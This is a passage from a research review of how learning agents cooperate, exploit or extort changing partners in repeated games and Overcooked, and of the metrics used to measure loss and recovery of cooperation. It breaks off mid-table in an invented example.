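A partner that defects instead of cooperating gains 41 points with the pure cooperator but loses 33 with amTFT. A learner can do more than always cooperate or always defect. It might have found a way to take a few coins without triggering punishment, so retraining the partner is a harder test of amTFT than a match against a constant defector.

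The learners started untrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether amTFT could get a partner that had already learned to defect to cooperate again. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the experiment in their modified Pong, but training was unstable with the discounting the experiment required.

Practice against learners can make cooperative agents harder to exploit. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained groups of agents to share resources, then trained a free-rider to take as much as it could from them. The paper's measure of the free-rider's advantage is close to 1 when free-riding gains little. It was between 1.8 and 2.2 against agents that had practised with a fixed exploiter, and roughly 1.2 to 1.5 against agents that had practised with one that learned. Several ways of training the learned exploiter worked about equally well.

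### When the partner does not learn as expected

An agent could instead try to steer its partner's learning, as LOLA does by predicting the partner's next update. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, one that treats other players as a fixed part of the environment. This assumption is wrong whenever the partner also tries to steer others.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that makes no assumption about how its partner learns. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game. Between episodes, it observes both players' policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode. It is trained to maximise its total reward over 100 episodes, so it can learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes the partner.

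In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3.

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
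| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA agents cooperate with each other, but LOLA did worse against M-FOS than it would have if both players had always defected. Lu and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to M-FOS planning for the distant future, while LOLA looks only one update ahead.

The result depends on how M-FOS was trained. The score of −0.73 comes from the version trained with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best networks at random and keeps the improvements. The version trained with PPO scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is close to full cooperation. The main results give the better version's score for each pairing. LOLA can therefore be exploited, but a capable learner will not necessarily find out how. M-FOS also had the advantage of seeing LOLA's policy directly.

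Much of the exploitation is extortion, in which an agent rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile for its partner. With the payoffs from the first section, suppose an agent cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner earns 1.5 points a round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and the agent earns 3.5. Against a partner that always played the best reply to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS learned a strategy close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012.

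A naive learner is easier to exploit because it improves only gradually. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection, so that the partner was always adapting to M-FOS's previous policy.

LOLA's assumption that its partner is a naive learner also fails when the partner is another LOLA agent. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, two drivers who both go straight lose 100 points each. LOLA soon learns to go straight, which forces a naive learner to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, both learned to go straight, and their average score was −85.96.

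Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found similar effects with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Two naive copies that trained together in the prisoner's dilemma both learned to defect and earned 1.00 point a round. When one copy instead trained over several of its partner's updates, it earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The partner's learning had left it with less than it could have earned by defecting.

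The same influence can also promote cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the steering agent an additional reward for mutual cooperation, the naive partner learned to cooperate and earned 2.86. In the Stag Hunt, the steering agent needed no additional reward because it already does best when both players cooperate, and both players' earnings rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Whether a learning partner is exploited or helped depends partly on what the steering agent is rewarded for.

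### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) compared naive learners with "learning-aware" agents, which train over a series of episodes during which a naive partner updates its weights several times. Learning-aware agents extort naive learners, but the researchers found that two learning-aware agents can push each other towards cooperation.

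The first experiments used simple policies whose returns could be calculated exactly. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they began by always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because an extorter makes cooperation its partner's best reply. Each therefore had an incentive to cooperate more, and the unfair part of the strategy disappeared.

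Cooperation also emerged when the agents trained in a mixed pool of naive and learning-aware partners. When the pool contained only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other. Learning-aware agents do not update their weights during a series, so an agent could observe how its behaviour changed a partner's learning only when that partner was a naive learner.

This also explains when LOLA works. LOLA models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. If LOLA simulates only a few updates, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort. After 20 updates, the simulated partner differs greatly from the real one. Two LOLA agents trained this way tried to extort each other and earned little. Their rewards improved when Meulemans and colleagues also trained them to respond to the partner's current policy.

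For neural networks, they developed a training method called COALA-PG. A naive learner usually updates its weights from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game has only a small effect on that update, but the updated partner then plays in all B games. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this game's current episode) + (1/B) × (reward in later episodes, added up over all B games)

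The method based on M-FOS omits the first 1/B factor, where B is the number of parallel games. With 16 games, it therefore gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, which favours immediate defection over influencing the partner.

Agents played the prisoner's dilemma with a mixed pool of partners, three-quarters of them naive learners, and were not told which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same networks trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate.

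In CleanUp-Lite, COALA-PG agents zapped each other less than agents trained with the other methods and shared the cleaning more evenly. They made naive partners do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with the other agents. A naive learner may therefore benefit from a partner that exploits it, if the alternative is conflict.

Agents cooperated on equal terms only when both were learning-aware. Learning-aware training protects an agent from the loop that defeats a pure cooperator, but a partner that learns naively can still expect a smaller share.

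### Partners that learn within an episode

The partners discussed so far learn by updating their weights between episodes. Weis and colleagues showed that similar dynamics can occur when a partner learns through its memory within a single game. Their agents learned to infer which fixed strategy they faced and switch to the best reply.

A new agent trained against one of these agents, whose weights were frozen, learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Memory helps a frozen agent respond to a partner that changes, but it also lets the partner steer the agent.

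Weis and colleagues then trained two extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during an episode, and the weight updates reinforced the change. The result depended on the learning algorithm. Agents that learned to predict the course of the game, and simulated 15 rounds ahead before acting, became cooperative. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

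Training in the mixed pool of learning agents and fixed strategies, described in the first section, combined these stages. Both algorithms learned to cooperate with other learning agents across ten random seeds. Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead:

- **No need to infer the partner.** The researchers told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learning agent.
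- **No variety of partners.** They removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only with another learning agent.

The first change is more revealing because the agents still met the same variety of partners. An agent that knows it faces another learner can use a separate policy for that case. It no longer has to work out what kind of partner it has from how that partner plays, so the partner has less chance to influence it.

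The effect of the second change is slightly less clear for the agents that predicted the game, because the researchers replaced the games between fixed strategies that these agents normally practiced on first with random moves. But the A2C agents never had this practice, and they ended up defecting too.

These results show that cooperation can emerge and last while both players are learning, but not that a frozen copy of the final agent would be safe from exploitation by a new learner. Weis and colleagues tried to exploit a frozen agent from the first stage but don't report the same test on the cooperators from the mixed pool.

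### Exploration among agents that share a network

Learning partners also explore, and their exploratory moves can look like defections. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a grid. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and saw only its own last move and theirs. All 900 used the same deep Q-network, so each agent's experience changed the policy for all of them.

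The agents chose actions at random, favoring those with higher Q values. A temperature that fell during training controlled how much they explored. Weng and Lee varied the temperature and the severity of the dilemma, D. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. When only one agent defected, it got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D. Averaged over 30 random seeds, cooperation after training declined as either exploration or D increased. With D fixed at 0.25, the pattern was similar for populations of 1,600 and 2,500.

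Weng and Lee's agents cooperated little because of a failure in training, not because a partner changed during play. The agents trained for 95,000 steps, and cooperation was then measured over another 5,000 with learning turned off, so no agent's policy was changing during the measurement. Training had also settled by then, so the agents had reliably learned to cooperate little.

Drift during training may still have contributed. Four cooperating neighbours could reflect stable cooperation at one stage of training and chance at another, but the network's input did not distinguish these stages. When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and a measure of training progress to the input, cooperation no longer declined with exploration. Adding only one of these signals was much less reliable. The two signals resemble the "fingerprint" that Foerster and colleagues used to label old experience.

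Outdated experience in the replay memory is a less likely cause. The memory held 90,000 examples and the 900 agents added 900 per step, so it contained only about the last 100 steps. The partners' policies would have changed little in that time.

Weng and Lee mainly blame the shared network, which is trained on conflicting experience from many agents. To support this explanation, they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. The highest dilemma severity at which cooperation survived then no longer fell steadily as exploration increased, and partly recovered. But they set the threshold for survival at 15% cooperation for the grouped agents and 55% for the fully shared network, because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separate networks produce more cooperation.

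Some of the lost cooperation may also reflect indifference between the two actions more than a learned preference for defection. As exploration increased, the gap between the Q values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. At the temperature used for testing, 0.10, shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the chance of choosing the better action from 73% to 55%. Agents with no preference would cooperate half the time, just below the 55% threshold for the shared network.

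## Human partners who adapt while they play

Within a single session, people learn the game, work out what the agent tends to do, take over tasks it leaves undone, make mistakes and get tired. One person can therefore make isolated errors, switch behavior suddenly and drift gradually, all within a few minutes. Much of this change is a response to the agent, as it is with a partner that is still training, but a person can respond after seconds of play instead of thousands of episodes. A person also usually wants the team to do well.

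People also act more slowly than agents. The version of Overcooked used in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* ran at ten steps a second, and people typically took three or four actions a second. A person who pauses might be unsure, waiting for the agent, or just pressing keys at a normal speed.

### When both players give way

Suppose a person and an agent meet head-on in a corridor two squares wide. They can pass if exactly one of them changes lane. If both change lane, or neither does, they still block each other.

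An agent that assumes a fixed partner expects the person to stay in the same lane, so it steps aside. The person expects the same of the agent and also steps aside. They now face each other in the other lane, and both return to the first. If they keep doing this, they will never pass, even though each is adapting to what the other just did.

Real players are less regular. If the agent changes lane with probability a at each step and the person does so with probability h, the chance that they get past each other at that step is

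a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)

and the average number of steps they need is 1 divided by this.

| Agent's chance of changing lane | Person's chance of changing lane | Chance of passing at each step | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | They never pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

Two players who both nearly always give way stay stuck for just as long as two who both rarely do. A pair does best when one player leads and the other follows, so an agent can sometimes help more by being predictable than by adapting.

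### Agents trained with a fixed model of a person

The Overcooked studies of human partners build on work by Carroll and colleagues, who collected 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as a training partner for a PPO agent, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests.

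Agents trained in self-play or population-based training scored far lower with this stand-in than with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Over 400 steps, the agent trained with the human model outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. The effect of agent type was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), as was the human-model agent's lead over self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01).

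The differences were smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapted to the agents, which the imitation network could not do. In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always moved right and then down, even when a person was standing in the way, so people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, where players circle a central counter, the self-play agents usually relied on players moving in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

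A rigid agent can therefore earn a respectable score because its human partner adapts to it. The total score doesn't show this, because it counts every delivery the pair makes, regardless of who made it possible.

Carroll and colleagues say they modelled the human policy as stationary, although real people learn as they play. Their agent therefore never trained with a partner who adapted to it, and could not learn to take advantage of that adaptation. They suggest using recurrent networks or an explicit model of how people learn.

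They also considered that the agent may have benefited from meeting a wider range of situations rather than from learning about people, since the human model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also have widened the range but did not solve the problem. A later experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible, though it used only artificial partners. Adding unfamiliar starting states to self-play closed much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners.

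### Agents that adjust to the person

Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, built an agent that adjusts to a person between games. It learns from recordings of people playing together and scores each possible action by multiplying two quantities:

action scores = g₁(y) × g₂(s)

The network g₁ turns the partner's identity y into a short list of numbers that describes the partner's strategy. The network g₂ turns the state s into a table that converts those numbers into a score for each action. When the agent meets a new person, it retrains only g₁ to better predict the person's recorded actions. Because g₂ stays fixed, the agent has much less to learn from a short game. The method assumes that the partners in the training recordings had settled on fixed strategies, but the researchers tested it with people who had not settled on one.

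Fifty people each played two 40-second games in the Counter Circuit kitchen with this agent and with each of four others. The agents updated themselves between the two games. In the second game, this agent averaged 26 ± 2 points, significantly more than any of the others (p < 0.05). If a delivery earned the usual 20 points, 26 points is little more than one soup per game.

The person had also practiced more by the second game. This was true for all five agents, so practice alone can't explain the difference between them. But some agents may be easier for people to learn to work with, and those agents would do better in the second game even without an update. Ruling this out would have required a copy of the agent that did not update.

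Shih and colleagues' simulated tests come closer to isolating the agent's contribution, because the partners were fixed imitations of people. Averaged over five kitchens, the agent's score rose from 21 to 24 after its update, a small gain relative to the uncertainty of about 2 on each figure. One comparison agent's score fell from 23 to 21.

Updating between games is also too late when a person changes strategy during a game. TALENTS, the method from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses fixed-share to update its estimate of its partner's strategy at every step. The researchers recruited 119 people to play three four-minute games each, all in the same one of three kitchens but with a different agent each time. They slowed the agents to human speed and excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the degrees of freedom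 in their tests, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings.

TALENTS scored significantly higher than both an agent trained directly with a population of partners and an agent trained with partners produced by a generative network (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated TALENTS above the directly trained agent for how smoothly the team worked (F(2,122) = 4.31, p = 0.02) and how much they trusted it (F(2,122) = 3.23, p = 0.04).

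People did well with TALENTS, but these results do not show that they did so because it tracked changes in their strategies. The comparison agents differed from TALENTS in both how they trained and how they adapted. The researchers tested the version without fixed-share, which failed to recover from a partner switch, only with artificial partners, so it might have done just as well with people.

### More varied training partners

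Other recent methods prepare agents to work with people by training them with a wider variety of artificial partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a population of self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then froze these agents and used them as partners to train a new agent. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some understanding of what the partner will do.

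They then asked 73 people to play 200 steps with this agent and each of five others, in random order. The new agent earned the highest average return in both kitchens tested, although it had never trained in either and four of the other agents had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and found it less frustrating. Its training partners never updated their weights, so it seems an agent can do well with people in a short game without practicing with partners that are still learning.

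In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched during training for simulated partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent, so that the agent practises where it is weakest. They report that the agent cooperated better with people than agents trained with five earlier methods.

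In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) divided the agent into two levels. A manager with a memory chooses a skill based on the game so far, and a second policy carries it out. The agent can switch skills during a game, but its training partners kept the same policy for the whole episode. Playing with 24 people, it outscored an earlier two-level agent in all five kitchens, for example by 118 to 80 in Cramped Room and 35 to 20 in Forced Coordination.

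*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, which the same three authors also published in 2026, trains the skills differently and reports a study with 19 people. Its average scores match the other paper's to within rounding in all five kitchens, for both the new agent and the earlier one, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. Both papers report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but their averages imply 30% to 75%.

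### Training with partners that adapt back

Robotics researchers had already modelled mutual adaptation. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues described a person who remembers only the recent past and may be more or less willing to adapt to the robot.

Whether the robot should persist with its own plan depends on how willing the person is to adapt. Suppose the robot's plan is worth 5 points more than the person's, each disagreement reduces the score by 1 point, and the person gives in with probability α after each disagreement. If the robot persists, it can expect 1/α disagreements, so persisting is better than following the person only if α is above 0.2. A person with α = 0.5 gives in after two disagreements on average, for a net gain of 3 points. With α = 0.1, persisting would lose 5 points on average, so the robot should follow the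 person instead. If the robot does not know α, it can learn about it by persisting for a while.

*NestRL* cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that, in repeated coordination games, no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every partner that adapts. For example, one partner might cooperate only with players whose first move is left, and another only with players whose first move is right. An agent that hasn't met its partner before can't know which move to make. Any practical method therefore has to assume something about how partners adapt.

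*NestRL* assumes that partners reason about each other to a limited depth. A level-0 player ignores its partner. A level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and a level-2 player adapts to level-1 players. In the formal model, an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, the agent is uncertain about both the state of the game and its partner, including what the partner believes. Exact calculation of these beliefs is impractical, so the method trains recurrent networks in stages:

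- **Level 0:** The researchers write a script for each of three recipes. Each script always makes the same dish.
- **Level 1:** Networks train with the scripts. They are not told which one they have, so they learn to find out and follow it.
- **Level 2:** The final agent trains with ten frozen level-1 networks.

A level-1 partner's weights stay the same, so it follows one policy, but that policy responds to what the level-2 agent does, much as tit-for-tat responds to the other player. The training therefore covers a person who responds to the agent, but not one who learns a new way of responding or gets tired.

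A counter divides the test kitchen in two, and each recipe needs one ingredient from each side. The pair has 40 steps per episode to deliver any one of the three dishes, and plays five episodes in a row.

Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their scripted partner in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps later. This is sensible with a partner that never switches recipes, but two level-1 agents may each wait for the other. Level-2 agents learned to go first, committing before their partner in 79.6% of episodes. In those episodes, the partner's first ingredient fitted the level-2 agent's recipe 84% of the time.

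The researchers trained each of six network designs with the scripts and, separately, with adaptive partners. They then tested the trained networks with level-1 partners that had not appeared in training. The designs differ mainly in how they represent a partner. The table shows how often a network and its partner delivered a dish.

| Design | Trained with fixed scripts | Trained with adaptive partners |
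|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| *NestRL*'s own design | 63% | 82% |

Training with adaptive partners helped every network design, and *NestRL*'s own was not the best, so the improvement comes more from the training partners than from the network. The test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners and had the same habit of waiting, so the results don't show how the agent would do with partners that adapt in other ways.

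An agent that learns to lead can still follow. In a version of Level-Based Foraging, the level-2 agent succeeded in 94% of episodes with fixed partners and 86% with adaptive ones, while the best comparison agent succeeded in 95% and 58%, respectively.

Leading is less useful when the partner may be unable to follow. In a larger kitchen, each partner could make only two of six recipes, and the agent was not told which. *NestRL* succeeded in 77% of episodes there, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, which had trained only with scripts. An agent built on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, with no training for the task, succeeded slightly more often than *NestRL* in the first kitchen (89% against 82%) but in only 33% of episodes in the larger one.

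*NestRL* probably did well in the larger kitchen mainly because it remembered its partner's abilities from earlier episodes. The researchers partly credit probing, in which the agent picks up an ingredient, watches the partner's reaction and changes recipe if necessary. But the agent's first ingredient already suited its partner in 87% of episodes. In the rest, it changed recipe 61% of the time and succeeded in 21% of the episodes where it did, so changing recipe led to success in fewer than 2% of all episodes.

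### *NestRL* with people

Twenty-five people then played in the three-recipe kitchen, after practising with scripted partners. Each played two rounds of five episodes with *NestRL* and two with PACE, in an order balanced across participants. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with *NestRL* and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). People felt less rushed with *NestRL* and rated it more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 against 2.56 for PACE. They also rated it higher for taking the initiative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

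The version of PACE in this study had trained only with scripted partners. In simulation, training PACE with adaptive partners raised its success rate from 56% to 83%, about the same as *NestRL*'s. A study with people that included the version trained with adaptive partners would show whether people benefit from the nested training itself.

Over the five episodes of a round, success rose with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the slopes differed significantly (p = 0.008). This difference in trend is better evidence of adaptation than a total score, because a team that was more skilled from the start could have a higher total without improving.

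But the improvement could have come from either player. The agent may have learned which recipe the person preferred, or the person may have learned to follow an agent that goes first. The simulated partners mostly followed, so the person may well have done much of the adapting. The high ratings for adaptiveness don't show which player adapted, because an agent that chooses early and clearly may also seem easy to coordinate with. The researchers measured who committed first only in games between artificial players. Measuring this in the human games too would show who was leading.

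A more direct test would be to clear the agent's memory after the fifth episode without telling the person. If success in the sixth episode fell to the level of the first, the improvement had depended on the agent's memory. If success stayed high, the person had probably learned how to work with the agent. The existing rounds don't separate these explanations, because participants were told that each round had a different partner, so they may also have started over.

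An experimenter could test how an agent responds to a change within a game by secretly asking the person to switch recipes or roles at a set moment. Comparing TALENTS with and without fixed-share in such games would show whether tracking the person's strategy helps. Neither the TALENTS study nor the *NestRL* study included such a planned change or identified when people changed strategy on their own.

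Tiredness is harder to study because experimenters usually try to keep it out of their results. Ahmad and colleagues tested only two agents with people so that the sessions would not be too tiring. They and several other teams also randomised the order of the agents so that tiredness would not favour one of them. Randomising also averages out the gradual change in the person, so the final scores can't show whether an agent coped with that change.

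## How loss and recovery of cooperation are measured

After a partner changes, one agent may lose a lot of reward briefly while another loses a little permanently. Researchers usually summarise the result in a single number, so which agent looks better can depend on the measure they choose.

### Comparing returns

The simplest measure compares the average return with changing partners to the average with partners who stay the same, as Zhang and colleagues did. This gives the overall loss in return from the changes. But an agent that recovers after every change can have the same average as one that never recovers.

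Some researchers measure the share of its return that an agent keeps. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), for example, measures this share as the partner's behaviour becomes noisier. Such ratios favour weak agents. An agent that falls from 20 points to 15 keeps 75% of its return, while one that scores 2 points with any partner keeps 100%.

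Another option is to switch partners halfway through an episode and compare the reward in each half, but the halves differ in other ways. In Overcooked, for example, the first half begins with an empty kitchen, while the second may begin with soup already cooking. The new partner may also be less capable than the old one.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* similarly compares early and late episodes with one partner. An agent that plays well from the start has little room to improve, so a small gain is hard to interpret without the returns themselves.

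### Following reward over time

Mon-Williams and colleagues plotted throughput, the rate of soup production, before and after a switch. They estimated throughput at step t as the slope of a straight line fitted to the cumulative reward from step t − 25 to step t + 25. The curve can show a drop and recovery that an average would hide.

The smoothing also spreads a sudden change over about 50 steps and makes short losses look shallow. If a steady flow of reward stopped for ten steps, the curve would fall only about 30% below normal. Measuring recovery also requires a reference level, such as throughput in episodes without a switch. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the agent's hidden states with those from such episodes but did not do the same for throughput, so their curves show that the agent adapted but not whether it recovered fully.

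Measuring recovery time requires a target. *CooT* counts the episodes the agent needs to reach its own usual return with the new partner. The count can depend on the direction of the switch. The agent needed six episodes after switching from a partner that avoided standing still to one that avoided picking up dishes, but only two after the reverse switch.

This target can be too easy. In the same kitchen, the agent averaged 47% of the return achieved by agents trained for each partner. It could therefore meet the target while getting about half the return possible with the new partner. Recovery time also doesn't measure how much return the agent lost before recovering, and it is undefined for an agent that never reaches the target. Leaving such agents out of the average would make a method look better than it is.

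*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines recovery gain as final performance minus the lowest performance after a change. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that falls to 0.1 and finishes at 0.6 gains 0.5, while one that falls only to 0.8 and finishes at 0.9 gains 0.1, although it performed better throughout. The framework therefore includes a separate check of whether the agent reached its target.

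The size of the first drop is not a sufficient measure either. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in changing environments. Two kinds of change caused similar initial losses, 35.98 and 36.63 points, but the size of the initial loss did not indicate how much would remain after several tasks.

### Forcing a deviation

An impulse-response test, such as the forced price cut described earlier, is more informative when compared with a second run of the same game without the deviation. The comparison separates the effect of the deviation from anything that would have happened anyway. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* averages the ratio of the deviating firm's profits in the two runs over 100 steps and subtracts 1.

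A return to normal after a deviation is weak evidence that the agents learned to respond to it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave pricing agents random Q-tables, prices still returned to their earlier level in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. Training shortened the return from 14 steps to about 5. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) adds that a price history records only one path through a policy, so it can't show how the agent would respond in states that play never reached.

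### Cooperative resilience

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, proposed a measure of cooperative resilience, which is a group's ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from disruptions to its joint welfare, and to improve afterwards. They tested the measure in Commons Harvest, a game in which players eat apples from trees. Apples grow back more readily when more are left on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears.

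The researchers first choose several indicators of welfare. The original version used the number of apples left, the number of trees left, equality of consumption and hunger. A later version used consumption, the number of apples left, inequality and hunger. Inequality is measured with a Gini index, which is 0 when everyone eats the same amount and rises as consumption becomes less equal. Hunger depends on how long players go between apples. Inequality and hunger have to be reversed so that higher values mean greater welfare.

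For each indicator, the researchers record a performance curve P(t) from games with a disruption and a reference curve R(t) from games without one. They then mark the time of the disruption, tᵢ, the time of the worst performance, t_f, and the end of the recovery period, t_r. The group need not have recovered by t_r. The failure profile F and the recovery profile G compare the areas under the two curves:

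F = ∫P(t)dt / ∫R(t)dt, from tᵢ to t_f

G = ∫P(t)dt / ∫R(t)dt, from t_f to t_r

The score for one indicator and one disruption is

J = [tᵢ + F(t_f − tᵢ) + G(t_r − t_f)] / t_r

A score of 1 means that performance matched the reference. If there are two disruptions, the researchers combine their scores as

(J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

and keep the result between 0 and 1. They repeat the calculation for any further disruptions. Scores of 0.5 and then 0.7 combine to 0.72, while the same scores in the opposite order combine to 0.48. The formula is meant to reward groups that learn from earlier disruptions.

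The last step is to take the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, which gives low scores extra weight. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6. A group therefore can't make up for severe hunger just by preserving its trees.

The formula for J counts all the time before the disruption as perfect performance, so the same response gets a higher score when the disruption comes later. Suppose a group performs at half its normal level for 200 steps after a disruption. If times are measured from the start of the game, the group scores 0.67 when disrupted at step 100 and 0.90 when disrupted at step 800.

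If the reference curve is flat, dividing performance into failure and recovery also makes no difference. F and G then add up performance after the disruption, so a short, deep loss can score the same as a long, shallow one.

### Results for reinforcement learning agents

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues trained agents with PPO, using networks without memory. In one set of tests, the researchers removed apples from the trees one, two or three times, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for each apple. Scores generally fell as the disruptions became larger or more frequent. However, at a probability of 0.3, agents scored higher with three disruptions than with two, and with two disruptions, they scored higher at 0.5 than at 0.3.

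The researchers attribute the first exception to the rule that rewards improvement. But a higher score after a later disruption does not show that the agents learned anything. Without memory, they could have learned from earlier disruptions only if their weights were still changing. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* also reported higher scores after a second change than after a first (62.15 against 55.94), but the tasks and changes differed, so this was not evidence of faster recovery. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the second exception comes from the agents' dynamics and variation between games. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the curves they show average only five episodes.

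In another set of tests, which comes closer to a change of partner, two bots that overharvested joined the game at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. Scores were lower the longer the bots stayed. The apple supply suggests that the PPO agents kept eating at the same rate after the bots left. Agents built on GPT-4 appeared to adjust their consumption and scored higher than the PPO agents in all three tests.

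That comparison is uncertain because each kind of agent had its own reference curve. A group that normally strips its trees has less to lose, so a disruption may barely lower its score. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by using a shared reference to compare people with language-model agents, each with and without communication. For each indicator, the reference was the median of the four groups' typical levels. This makes the groups comparable, but a single number does not reflect how the apple supply normally changes during a game.

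### Training agents for resilience

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used the measure to rank 500 games between random players by resilience. They learned a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked games, then trained two PPO agents on a combination of this reward and an individual reward for eating apples.

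In test games of up to 5,000 steps, the researchers removed apples, slowed their regrowth, and later made one agent move at random for 150 steps. The agents took the last apple in only 13.2% of games. They ate more and made the apples last longer than random players, ordinary PPO agents and QMIX agents did. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not that of the QMIX agents. Each score covers all three disruptions, so it doesn't show how well the other agent coped when its partner began to move at random.

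In a larger game with four agents, the combined reward reduced the number of games in which agents took the last apple from 25 to 6 out of 50, compared with ordinary PPO, but the average resilience scores (0.889 and 0.814) did not differ significantly. Resilience scores can therefore be similar even when groups differ greatly in how often they exhaust their resources. Excessive caution can also raise the score. Some of the other learned rewards produced high scores because the agents preserved apples instead of eating them, so the researchers also considered individual rewards when choosing the best version.

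The 2025 and 2026 studies also define F and G differently, as integrals of the ratio P/R. As printed, their formula counts the length of each period twice, so an unaffected group would not score 1. The intended measure is presumably the average ratio. The average ratio would still differ from the original measure, because it weights moments when apples are normally scarce as heavily as moments when they are plentiful. Scores from the different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

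### One switch, three measures

An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. Two agents each play a 600-step cooperative game, and their partners change at step 300. Each agent earns 10 points every 50 steps with the old partner, but can earn at most 8 with the new one, which is weaker. The table shows the points each agent earns after the switch.

| Steps after the switch | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | 201–250 | 251–300 |
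|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
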